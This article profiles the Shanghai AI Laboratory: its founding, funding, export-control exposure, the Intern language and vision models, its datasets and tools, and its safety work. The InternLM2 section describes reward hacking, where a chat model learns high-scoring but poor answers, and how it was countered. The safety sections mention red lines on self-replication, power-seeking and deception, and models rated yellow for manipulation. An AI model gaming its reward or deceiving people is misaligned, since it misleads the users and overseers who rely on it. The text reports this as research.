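# Shanghai AI Laboratory: its founding, leadership, Intern models and research programme

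## Founding, governance, money and computing power

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室), or Shanghai AI Lab, is a state-backed research institute in Shanghai. The city's government unveiled it in July 2020. The laboratory trains and releases language and vision models under the name Intern, publishes datasets and testing tools, and helps write China's AI safety standards. In recent years it has focused more on AI for scientific research. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, a computer scientist and the founder of the AI company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who previously worked at IBM and JD.com, has run it since July 2024.

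Descriptions of the laboratory's work use several technical terms. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output; large language models have billions of them. A model has open weights if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, even if the developer has not released the training data and code. A base model is a trained model used as the starting point for further training. In continued pre-training, the developer trains the base model on a large body of new data. A mixture of experts is a model with many sub-networks and a small router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them, which reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts its parameters according to a score for each result. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring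 rule, used to compare models.

### The launch

Acting mayor Gong Zheng unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the last day of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual congress and trade fair in Shanghai. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020), a China Daily article, reports that participants at the ceremony signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan, including eight AI investment funds and 36 industrial projects from companies such as Baidu and Huawei. The city also launched an AI industry association, an open laboratory called Baiyulan and an "empowerment center" in the Zhangjiang area. The article doesn't link any of the 30 billion yuan to the laboratory, so the figure doesn't indicate its starting budget. The setting does show that the city wanted the laboratory's research to serve the local AI industry.

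The laboratory's leaders were scientists. Epicareer's *上海人工智能实验室*, a recruitment page that carries the laboratory's description of itself, lists three: Tang; Andrew Yao, a theoretical computer scientist who had won the Turing Award; and Chen Jie, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

### Legal form and national status

The same description calls the laboratory a "national-level new-type research institute". MERICS's *Profile*, a short study by a Berlin-based China think tank, likewise counts it among the country's "New R&D Institutes". The Chinese term for this category is 新型研发机构, and China's Ministry of Science and Technology set out general rules for it in 2019 guidance. These institutes are independent legal entities whose main business is research, with several kinds of investor and flexible hiring. They may register as public institutions, companies or private non-profit organisations,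 so the label does not show which legal form a given laboratory has.

The category of new-type institution exists because the older forms are rigid. A university must teach students and award degrees. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences belongs to an academy under the central government and has traditionally filled permanent posts on state pay scales. An ordinary company needs to earn a return for its owners. A new-type institution can take public money for long-term research, as an academy institute does, but hire on contract and compete with companies on pay. This matters a good deal in AI, where the people a state laboratory wants can usually earn much more in industry.

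Shanghai's science department, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, registers these institutions in the city and assesses their performance. It had 36 on file in its review of 2025. The commission counts them separately from the city's universities, national laboratories and 15 Chinese Academy of Sciences institutes.

It is harder to establish who formally controls the laboratory. A Chinese public institution registers under a sponsoring body, normally a government department. Under the 2019 guidance, a new-type institution should also have a council that takes the main decisions, a director who runs it from day to day, and an internal Party organisation. Neither China Daily's account of the launch nor the laboratory's description of itself mentions a registered sponsor, council or Party committee, and the general rules are weak evidence of how this particular laboratory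 is governed. Its visible ties are to the municipal government. The acting mayor launched it, and the city's science commission issues research grants jointly with it.

"National-level" is a looser term than "national laboratory" (国家实验室), which is a formal status at the top of China's laboratory system, above the much larger group of national key laboratories. According to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, the city had three national laboratories and 44 national key laboratories at the end of 2022. The commission did not name the three national laboratories.

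There is indirect evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory is formally a national laboratory. In its review of 2025, the commission credits national laboratories with leading new alliances in brain-computer interfaces, drug discovery and "scientific intelligence", the Chinese term for AI in science. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of the Shanghai Science and Technology Intelligence Alliance* (2025), a newswire item, reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory launched a scientific intelligence alliance with more than ten other institutions in September 2025. If both sources refer to the same alliance, the laboratory holds national status.

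The laboratory's other names also suggest that it is a national laboratory, but the source for them is weaker. labindex's *PJLab*, an online directory entry, gives the official name as Pujiang Laboratory (浦江实验室), explains PJLab as its abbreviation, and calls the institution a "core National Laboratory". The entry cites no sources and contains at least one error, listing the computer-vision researcher Qiao Yu as director, a post that Zhou holds. It also calls the laboratory both a national laboratory and a new-type institution, although the city counts these categories separately. Both descriptions could be correct if a single staff works under two official names, a common arrangement in Chinese administration, but this is conjecture. Formal national laboratory status is likely but unproven.

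Several Shanghai institutions have confusingly similar names. Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), which carries a report from the magazine Outlook Weekly, credits the same science programme first to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and later in the text to the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The two are separate bodies, and the programme belongs to the laboratory. The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science is also distinct from the laboratory. The commission lists it as a separate institution, although labindex presents it as the laboratory's channel for scientific work.

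### Tang Xiao'ou, SenseTime and the universities

Tang was a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) who specialised in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. After a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tang built up a research group at CUHK, the Multimedia Laboratory, and in 2014 founded SenseTime with people from that group. The company became known for face recognition. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over the use of such technology against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. SenseTime was therefore already under American export restrictions when Shanghai AI Laboratory began work with Tang as director.

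Like Tang, Lin Dahua links the laboratory to SenseTime. He is a CUHK professor and SenseTime co-founder, and labindex lists him among the laboratory's senior researchers. The public laboratory and the private company also released technology together. Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform* describes one such release, OpenGVLab, and joint language models followed. Their announcements do not make clear how they divided the costs and the rights to the results. labindex also writes, again without a source, that the laboratory trains its large models on SenseTime's computing infrastructure.

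The laboratory also names Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University, Zhejiang University and CUHK as strategic partners. On 27 September 2021, the laboratory and CUHK opened the CUHK Interdisciplinary Artificial Intelligence Research Institute on the university's campus. Under an agreement from earlier that year, they were to recruit researchers together, train young people jointly and share their results (CUHK, 2021). The institute was also to develop teaching programmes in AI. The institute says on its page that it serves the "major needs of the country" and the development of the Greater Bay Area, which joins Hong Kong and Macao to nine cities in Guangdong.

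The guests included academics and officials, among them Hong Kong's secretary for innovation and technology, a department head from Beijing's Liaison Office there, and Zhang Quan, the director of Shanghai's science commission. In a speech at the opening, Tang, the laboratory's director, presented the municipal project as a national one, only a year after its launch. He called the laboratory "a new national research institution in AI centred in Shanghai" and described a network of innovation centres in Beijing, Hangzhou and other large cities, with the Hong Kong institute as its southern base.

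Tang died in December 2023, aged 55. According to MERICS, Zhou Bowen has headed the laboratory since July 2024.

### Money and staff

How Shanghai funds such bodies is clearer than how much it gives them. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality reported for 2024 that new-type institutions with strategic tasks receive long-term funding. Its review of 2025 describes a "budget plus negative list" mechanism, apparently for the same group. The commission sets an overall budget and a list of forbidden uses, leaves other spending to the institution, and guarantees support for three to five years. Conventional Chinese research grants tie money to particular budget lines in advance. The newer method suits AI research better because a laboratory may need to move a large sum from salaries to computing time within months.

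The commission promises national laboratories steady local funds to match central money, full autonomy in spending, and permanent buildings. If the Shanghai AI Laboratory holds that status, it can draw on both central and municipal budgets.

The laboratory also helps award research grants, and so has a part in choosing what other researchers in Shanghai work on. In April 2025 it and the city issued a joint call for research proposals on large general-purpose models (Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知*, 2025). Any organisation in Shanghai could apply. The grants were small. Two of the research directions were robots that explore their surroundings and learn new skills by themselves, and models that keep improving after release. The call offered to fund at most two projects in each, at 500,000 yuan per project for the first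 year. One stated aim was to make better use of the laboratory's role as a platform for innovation.

According to labindex, the laboratory's total budget is 5 to 8 billion yuan a year (roughly $700 million to $1.1 billion), much of it from a municipal AI fund. No primary source supports this estimate. Epicareer, a job site, lists 201 to 500 employees, but this is a size bracket and not a count by the laboratory. Even the lowest budget and the highest headcount would give 10 million yuan per employee a year. Heavy spending on computers could explain part of this high ratio, but at least one of the figures is probably wrong.

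The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025) advertised posts at the laboratory to applicants worldwide. The research posts covered large models, "embodied" AI for robots, trustworthy AI, AI for science, and AI systems and data. The most senior post, "leading scientist", was for people who would define the fundamental problems of a field. The notice also listed openings in industrial innovation and management support.

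### Computing power and US export controls

Training large models takes thousands of accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. According to labindex, the laboratory has its own cluster of more than 30,000 accelerators in Lingang, on Shanghai's south-eastern edge. The figure is unsourced but at least physically plausible. If all the chips matched Nvidia's A100, a common accelerator from 2020, they would deliver about 9,400 P, where one P is a million billion operations per second. According to Fudan University's page, Shanghai's computing platform makes a combined 140,000 P available to companies, along with 1 billion yuan a year in vouchers to pay for it. Those are the city's resources, and neither number measures what the laboratory owns or may use.

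Exporters need a US licence to send advanced AI chips to China, whether or not the buyer is on a blacklist, so the controls apply to the Shanghai laboratory simply because it is in China. Until recently, Chinese developers could instead rent such chips in foreign data centres. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to stop this. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, a change the bureau called a "logical extension" of the existing rule. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* expected a possible short-term disruption of supply in China, with the size of the effect depending on enforcement and Chinese chipmakers' capacity. It is not known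 whether the Shanghai laboratory rented computing power abroad or how the new rule affects it.

Being placed on the Entity List would add a further barrier, because it can extend the licence requirement from advanced chips to ordinary American goods and software. Two comparable Chinese institutes were added in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institute in Shenzhen, in January. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, probably the Shanghai laboratory's closest counterpart, followed later in the year. It called the decision a "mistake" and demanded its reversal, according to Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. These cases show that Washington is willing to list such institutes, but they do not establish whether the Shanghai laboratory is itself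 listed.

The Shanghai laboratory is not on a second American list, which the Department of War publishes under Section 1286 of a 2019 defence law to name foreign institutions that it links to unauthorised transfers of technology. The July 2026 version, in the USC Office of Ethics and Compliance's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List*, omits the laboratory but adds two of its partners, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The risk-analysis firm Kharon explains that, since the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the department has not been allowed to fund fundamental research that involves a listed institution. An American group with funding from the department could therefore lose it by working with the laboratory on a project that included Fudan researchers.

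Because foreign chips are scarce, Chinese laboratories have a reason to combine whatever hardware they can get, and the laboratory's DeepLink project is meant to help them do so. Most AI programs rely on Nvidia's tools, and each Chinese chipmaker has its own, so engineers have to adapt the basic operations for every type of chip. Using several types in a single training run is harder. The chips must exchange partial results at every step, and the fast ones wait for the slow ones unless the software divides the work to match their speeds.

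In March 2026 the laboratory launched a DeepLink platform that connects supercomputing centres, used mainly for precise scientific simulations, with AI computing centres, which do faster and less precise arithmetic for training models. A scientific project may need both, for example to simulate a material and then train a model on the results. According to Qiao Yu, whom Xinhua identifies as assistant to the director, the platform schedules work across both kinds of machine and already connects the country's main centres (程 and 董, 2026, *上海人工智能实验室发布超智融合算力平台 破解科研算力孤岛难题*). The laboratory also invited national supercomputing centres, large companies and universities to contribute capacity.

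If the platform works as Qiao described, the size of the laboratory's own cluster matters less than it would for a company, because the laboratory can send work to other institutions' machines. But scheduling jobs across many centres is easier than training one large model on a mixture of chips, since each job can still run on a single type of hardware. Xinhua reported a marked gain in speed on complex scientific problems but gave no measurements and did not name the chipmakers.

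## Open language models, vision models and datasets, 2021 to 2025

On 17 November 2021, sixteen months after the laboratory's launch, SenseTime (2021) announced INTERN, a general-purpose vision model developed jointly with the laboratory, CUHK and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The model's Chinese name, 书生, means "scholar". Zhang (2021), reporting for a Chinese electronics newspaper, wrote that it evokes someone who gains ability through steady study.

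### INTERN

Computer vision at the time needed a separate model for almost every task, and each model needed its own large set of labelled images. In *INTERN*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed training one model extensively, then adapting it to new tasks with little further training. In an "amateur" stage, the model learned from pairs of images and text. Copies of it then became "experts" in single skills, such as classifying a whole image, drawing boxes around objects or labelling every pixel. In the "generalist" stage, small modules passed information between the experts. For a new task, a developer could leave the generalist unchanged and train only a small output layer.

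The team tested INTERN on 26 datasets, often using only a tenth of the usual training images. With ResNet-50, a standard network, INTERN averaged 74.3% on 20 classification datasets using a tenth of the images. The same network averaged 73.0% using all the images after ordinary pretraining on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For object detection, the corresponding scores were 87.7 and 79.5. The expert models did much worse outside their own skill. The detection expert, for example, scored 53.9% on classification. Adapting INTERN to a new task takes less data, but its own training drew on a collection of 10 billion image-text pairs, 36 million classified images and 25 million labelled boxes.

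Yicai Global reported that the partners opened the OpenGVLab platform in February 2022, with a public benchmark for general vision models. INTERN 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, followed in March 2023. SenseTime (2023) reported 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet using only public data, and claimed it was the largest and most accurate open-source model in the world. The model's release on OpenGVLab let others check the results.

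### InternLM and InternLM2

In 2023 the laboratory moved into language models with SenseTime and three universities. *InternLM*, a technical report, describes their first model, and the team made "Intern" the name of a whole series. The model had 104 billion parameters and was trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), three quarters of them from the web. The team reported a speed of 203.6 tokens per second on each of 1,024 graphics processors, so one pass through the data would take about 89 days.

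| Model | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 2023 | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | Not released with the report |
| InternLM2 | January 2024 | 1.8, 7 and 20 billion | 2.0 to 2.6 trillion | Open; free commercial use on application |
| InternLM2.5 | July and August 2024 | 1.8, 7 and 20 billion | Not stated | Open; free commercial use on application |
| InternLM3 | January 2025 | 8 billion | 4 trillion | Open; Apache 2.0 licence |

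The 104-billion-parameter model did best on Chinese exams. It scored 65.6 on questions from China's college entrance exam, against 51.3 for ChatGPT. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, it tied with ChatGPT at about 67, while GPT-4 scored 86.4. It was poor at mathematics, solving 4.5% of a set of competition problems, against 26.4% for ChatGPT. The team took the ChatGPT and GPT-4 figures from published papers, so the test conditions may have differed. The Decoder's *With InternLM, China enters the race for large language models* noted that the team had published documentation but no model, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. The models the team released that year were smaller, with 7 and 20 billion parameters.

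InternLM2 was much more open. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team prepared the training text, which most developers pass over. Web pages made up 86% of the text by volume. The team removed near-duplicates, blocked about 13 million web domains as unsafe, and trained small classifiers to filter out advertisements, pornography and abuse. For about 90% of the training steps, they trained the model on texts of up to 4,096 tokens. For another 9%, half the material could be up to 32,000 tokens long, to teach the model to connect distant passages.

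A final training phase used 24 billion tokens of selected material, mostly on science and technology. This was only about 1% of the total, but it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of factual questions from 28.4 to 42.2. Developers can evidently change benchmark results a great deal by choosing what a model is trained on last. Cai and colleagues said they had filtered out test questions, and they checked for leaks using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 20-billion-parameter model predicted the text of the GSM8K test problems no better than that of similar new problems, which is some evidence against a leak. It predicted the problems in GSM8K's public training set much better, a sign of heavy training on that type of question. The report gives the 7- and 20-billion-parameter base models identical scores on all five general exams, which is probably a copying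 error.

### How InternLM2 combined conflicting preferences

Developers commonly finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chat model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Cai and colleagues tackled two weaknesses of this method. The first is that human preferences can conflict. For example, the most helpful answer to a question about poisons may also be dangerous. The second is reward hacking, in which a chat model learns to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

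Meta's Llama 2 handled conflicting preferences with separate reward models, which used more memory and were slower. InternLM2 used a single reward model and placed an instruction before each conversation to indicate which kind of preference applied. A poem and a mathematical proof would have different instructions. The chat model did not receive these instructions. The team trained the reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs of answers, from fields including dialogue, poetry, coding and mathematics.

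The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. For a pair in which people preferred answer $i$ to answer $j$, it converts the difference in scores into a probability $P = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training then reduces this loss:

$$L = -\left(1 - 2\max\left(0,\; P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^{2} \log P$$

The factor $-\log P$ is the ordinary penalty, which is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the ranking people chose. The bracket reduces it further for easy pairs. If $P$ is 0.9, the bracket squared is 0.04 and the loss drops from 0.105 to 0.004. If $P$ is 0.4, the reward model has ranked the pair in the wrong order and the full loss of 0.92 remains. Training therefore concentrates on the hard pairs. An extra penalty rises steeply as a score approaches 5 or −5, which keeps scores on the same scale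 from one version of the reward model to the next.

During reinforcement learning, the chat model answered about 200,000 different prompts. The reward model scored each answer, a "critic" model estimated the expected score, and the algorithm made answers that scored above that estimate more likely. The algorithm also penalized the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original chat model.

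The team ran three such rounds. After each one, it looked for tricks the chat model had learned and wrote new preference pairs for the reward model to correct them. Between 20 and 100 pairs were enough to suppress a given trick. Human annotators also compared answers from different stages of training, which was slower but improved the reward model more generally.

To test the instructions, Cai and colleagues trained the reward model with and without them and measured how often it agreed with human choices. With the instructions, agreement rose from 68.3% to 75.4% on summaries and from 69.2% to 75.8% on Reddit replies, but only from 72.5% to 73.2% on harmlessness and from 73.3% to 75.1% on one of the two helpfulness sets. The method was therefore most useful for telling different kinds of writing apart, and there is weaker evidence that it settles the conflict between helpful and harmless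 answers.

Reinforcement learning raised the 20-billion-parameter chat model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, from 8.0% to 21.8%. But it lowered the model's score on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model has followed exact instructions, from 48.7 to 42.2.

### InternLM2.5 and InternLM3

InternLM2.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in mathematics and long documents. The InternLM team reported that the 20-billion-parameter base model's score on competition mathematics problems rose from 32.7% to 48.0%. One 7-billion-parameter version accepted a million tokens, the length of several long books. According to the team's guide to long inputs, they trained this version on texts of 256,000 tokens and added synthetic data to preserve its other skills. It could find a single fact hidden anywhere in a million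 tokens, but this is far easier than reasoning about the whole text. Running it at full length required four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 processors. Alibaba's Qwen team later released two open models with the same capacity, listed on Hugging Face as Qwen2.5-1M.

For InternLM3, the team concentrated on data quality. In an announcement reproduced by the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope, the laboratory said that 4 trillion tokens of refined text were as effective as the 18 trillion used for leading open models. Software agents sorted the data into millions of subject areas, checked samples for errors and adjusted the cleaning for each area. Other models generated additional training text. The team claimed to have cut training costs by more than 75%. The smaller token count alone implies a saving of about 78%, so the team's figure probably leaves out the cost of refining and generating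 the data.

InternLM3 could answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning. In InternLM's published results, the model scored 83.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems using its reasoning mode, compared with 72.4% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such mode. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU, at 76.6 and 76.8, and Qwen scored higher on one of two coding tests.

These scores are now out of date. Qwen overtook InternLM as a base for further work, and even the laboratory's own vision team came to prefer it. The InternLM team has since shifted its focus to the Intern-S series for science.

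### InternVL

InternVL is the laboratory's family of models that take both images and text. *InternVL* (2024) introduced the first version, enlarging the image encoder to 6 billion parameters and gradually matching its output to a language model. Later versions keep the same basic design.

Software first cuts the image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, in a grid that suits the image's shape. An image 1,344 pixels wide and 896 high gives six tiles. A vision encoder then divides each tile into 1,024 patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. To save computation, the software merges neighbouring vectors in groups of four, which leaves 256 per tile. A small two-layer network converts these into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the 1,536 vectors from the six tiles and the user's question as input, and writes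 its answer one token at a time.

Developers usually train a language model on text alone and attach a vision encoder afterwards, often keeping parts of the language model fixed so that it doesn't lose its earlier skills. In *InternVL3*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained on images and text together in a single stage, adjusting every parameter. They used about 200 billion tokens, three quarters of them from material with images or video. The model learned to predict only the text, with the images as context.

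Zhu and colleagues call this "native" training, but to save computing power they started the language model from the trained weights of Qwen2.5 or, in one of the seven sizes, InternLM3. For the InternLM3 version, the new stage used only a twentieth as many tokens as the base model's original training, which used 4 trillion. The method is closer to continued pre-training than to learning images and text together from the start.

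A language model numbers its tokens' positions to keep track of their order, and long videos can use up the available range. InternVL3 can also count each image token as a fraction of a position. If that fraction is one sixteenth, an image tile of 256 tokens takes up 16 positions instead of 256.

The largest version scored 72.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. Qwen2.5-VL, its main open rival, scored 70.2%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.7%. Qwen2.5-VL was slightly better at reading documents and infographics. The two middle sizes allow a rough comparison of language models. The version with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.3 on a group of image benchmarks, and the version with the slightly larger InternLM3-8B averaged 72.4. The difference is small, but it helps explain why the next generation did not use InternLM.

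*InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) presented models in nine sizes, all of which use Alibaba's Qwen3 or OpenAI's open GPT-OSS. The largest is a mixture of experts with 241 billion parameters, of which 28 billion are active for each token. The team trained the models' reasoning in two steps. The models first learned from a fixed collection of better and worse answers, which takes little compute. They then generated several answers to each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

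A faster edition, InternVL3.5-Flash, uses a small "router" network to send plain patches of an image to the language model as 64 tokens and complicated ones as 256. To train the router, Wang and colleagues measured how much the answer changed when they compressed each patch. Flash uses half as many image tokens with almost no loss in performance. Together with a method that runs the vision encoder and the language model on separate processors, this made InternVL3.5 up to 4.05 times as fast as InternVL3.

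The largest model scored 77.7% on MMMU, 5.5 points higher than InternVL3. The improvement cannot all be due to the laboratory's training methods, because the underlying Qwen model was also newer and more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues found that the model still trailed OpenAI's GPT-5 by 3.9% on average across many benchmarks.

### Data and software

InternVL3's training text came mainly from InternLM2.5's training collection, and InternVL3.5 used the same family of sources. Much of the laboratory's public work on data comes from OpenDataLab, which is both a platform for sharing datasets and the team that builds tools for them. The main public collection is WanJuan, in Chinese and English. *WanJuan* (2023) describes a text part with more than 600 million documents and over a terabyte of data from web pages, books, patents, textbooks and exams. Other parts pair images with text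 or contain video. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) introduced a further set of English web text in February 2024.

Books and scientific papers are valuable training material because they are long and carefully written, but many exist only as PDF files. A PDF records where each character sits on the page, but often not the reading order. Simple extraction can run two columns together, scramble a table or garble an equation, and a model would then learn from the damaged text. In *MinerU*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented an open-source tool that uses separate models to find a document's layout and recognise its formulas, then applies rules to clean up the result. It outputs text in reading order, with headings, tables and formulas marked, in a format that other programs can process.

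Accuracy depends heavily on the type of page. *MinerU2.5* (2025) reports test results as edit distance, roughly the share of characters that someone would have to change to correct the output. An earlier MinerU pipeline scored 0.023 on academic papers, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.018, and 0.074 on newspapers, where GPT-4o scored 0.625. But the pipeline scored 0.424 on slides, far worse than either of those models. MinerU2.5 replaced the pipeline's separate tools with a vision-language model. The laboratory later used MinerU to prepare data for Intern-S2.

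OpenCompass is the laboratory's evaluation suite, and most of the InternLM scores above come from it. For multiple-choice questions, it can either compare the probabilities a model assigns to each option or grade an answer the model writes, and the choice of method affects the score. The laboratory builds both the models and the test software, which is an obvious conflict of interest, but it publishes the test settings so that others can repeat the runs. The InternLM team also warns on its GitHub page that results may differ between versions of OpenCompass.

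Two other tools help people use the models. XTuner is for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The laboratory also used it for Intern-S2. InternLM describes LMDeploy as a tool that compresses models and runs them for users. It can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which reduces the storage for a 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, small enough for an ordinary graphics card. XTuner, LMDeploy and OpenCompass all carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

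There is some evidence of outside use, but it does not show how widespread that use is. *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes a psychological counselling model built on InternLM2. InternLM's page on Hugging Face showed a figure of 14,800 for InternLM3, apparently a count of recent downloads.

### How open the models are

The laboratory has been most open with its model weights. For InternLM2, it released versions from before and after the final phase of pre-training, and from before and after reinforcement learning, so researchers could study what each stage changed. Companies had to apply for a free licence to use them commercially. The laboratory dropped that requirement for InternLM3, and the files InternLM posted carry the Apache 2.0 licence, but the release included only the finished chat model. In the vision family, OpenGVLab's *InternVL2_5-8B* has the equally permissive MIT licence.

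Code is also widely available, including InternEvo, the software used to train InternLM2. Cai and colleagues found that InternEvo used 53% of the processors' theoretical speed when training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 of them, compared with about 36% for Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a widely used alternative. This difference matters a good deal because the laboratory has limited access to chips.

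Data is the least open part of these releases. The text used to train InternLM2 was about 13.5 terabytes, many times more than in the original WanJuan release. An outside group could follow the published recipe but could not reproduce the model exactly. INTERN's 10 billion image-text pairs were only partly open. In a comparison with rival models, Zhu and colleagues marked InternVL3's training data as available, but added in a footnote that they were still organising it and would list it in a later revision. Even the complete set would not be enough to rebuild most versions of InternVL3, because they start from Qwen2.5, whose training data Alibaba has not released.

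## Zhou Bowen's leadership and the laboratory's role in AI safety

Zhou Bowen had become the laboratory's director by the time it released InternLM2.5 in July 2024. He studied engineering in China and took a doctorate at the University of Colorado. According to *Bowen Zhou*, his Tsinghua University staff profile, he worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017. He rose from research scientist to research director and became chief scientist of the Watson Group, IBM's AI business. He then ran the cloud and AI business of the Chinese online retailer JD.com until November 2021. A month later he founded Frontis.ai, an AI start-up. He also holds a chair in electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

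Zhou's Tsinghua profile lists him as director from 1 April 2024, while MERICS dates his leadership from July. Every date on the profile is the first of a month, so the day is probably a placeholder, but his own university is the better source for the month. MERICS also mentions an inaugural speech at the World AI Conference, which took place that July, so Zhou most likely took up the post in April and first appeared in public as director in July.

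The TsinghuaC3I research group's page *Bowen Zhou*, which has figures from August 2026, calls Zhou the founder of Frontis.ai, and the staff profile lists that role as current. Neither page mentions an executive post or a shareholding, so there is no evidence that he still manages the company.

### How Zhou says he runs the laboratory

*上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan and Jiang, 2026) is an interview with Zhou for the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. He said the laboratory had moved away from the usual hierarchy of institute heads. In each field, young researchers choose an academic committee, which sets research directions, allocates resources and evaluates results. He said the laboratory gives no weight to titles and honours and considers only whether the work solves a real problem.

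A separate centre supports ideas that most of the field would doubt. Applicants explain what is new about their idea rather than write a long proposal. Successful applicants get extra computing power and staff to pursue the idea alongside the laboratory's main work. A project may grow into one of the laboratory's main tasks or lead to a product. Zhou also counts a project as a success if it proves that an approach doesn't work, because others can then avoid it. He said one doctoral student whose idea was accepted now leads a bigger team than senior researchers do.

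This is the director's own account. He gave no figures for the number of projects or the computing power the committees control. He also did not say who decides when a committee's preferences conflict with a government assignment, an important question for a state-backed laboratory.

### The AI-45° Law

In his inaugural speech, Zhou called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety, according to MERICS. In December 2024, he and three colleagues turned this view into a principle in *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024). They described the state of the field as "crippled AI", because developers have improved capability much faster than safety and usually add protections only after finding a fault. They argued that the two should advance at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. They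 allowed some deviation from the line but did not specify how much.

Yang and colleagues placed "red lines" for catastrophic outcomes in the lower right of the graph, the dangerous region where capability is high and safety is low. They took these lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The red lines cover autonomous replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A "yellow line" gives warning before a system reaches a red one. Developers would run only basic tests on models below the yellow line and would need much stronger evidence of safety for models above it.

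The paper also sets out five levels of trustworthy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities:

1. **Perception:** the system gathers and interprets information reliably.
2. **Reasoning:** people can follow and check its reasoning.
3. **Decision-making:** its decisions, including those of robots, fit human values, and people can intervene.
4. **Autonomy:** it adapts and improves by itself without leaving ethical limits.
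5. **Collaboration:** it works safely with people and other AI systems.

Yang and colleagues put the laboratory's InternLM at the first level, along with Llama and Qwen. They put OpenAI's o1-preview at the second because it checked safety policies while reasoning. They expect the higher levels to require systems that can consider what would have happened if they had acted differently. Current methods mostly fit a model to good examples or correct it through feedback. Yang and colleagues left empirical tests of the scheme to later work.

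The main difficulty with the "law" is that capability and safety have no common unit. If a new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on both a capability test and a safety test, each out of 100, its progress follows the 45-degree line. If the safety test were scored out of 200, the same model would gain 20 points on it, and its progress would follow a line at about 63 degrees. The scales may also have different limits. A safety score such as the share of dangerous requests refused stops at 100%, while the length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit.

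The line therefore can't measure whether safety is keeping pace with capability, but it can still help with a simpler comparison. If newer models score higher on a fixed capability test and lower on a fixed safety test, developers are moving in the wrong direction, whatever units the tests use.

In the July 2026 interview, Zhou told Fan and Jiang that people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but that he now compares AI development to climbing a mountain, where every step up needs a safe foothold. In his analogy, climbers should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stop moving for the sake of safety. This is arguably a better guide to policy than the 45-degree line, because it requires a safety check before each advance and doesn't depend on comparing two rates. But it assumes that a safe foothold is always available, and so doesn't cover cases where developers can't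 make the next step safe and would have to stop.

### Testing models for severe risks

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report by the laboratory, applies it to 18 models, none of them from the laboratory's Intern family. Thirteen were open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, and five were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

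The team sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger protections and a controlled release, and developers should not develop or release a red-zone model further until they have reduced the risk.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly yellow |
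| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
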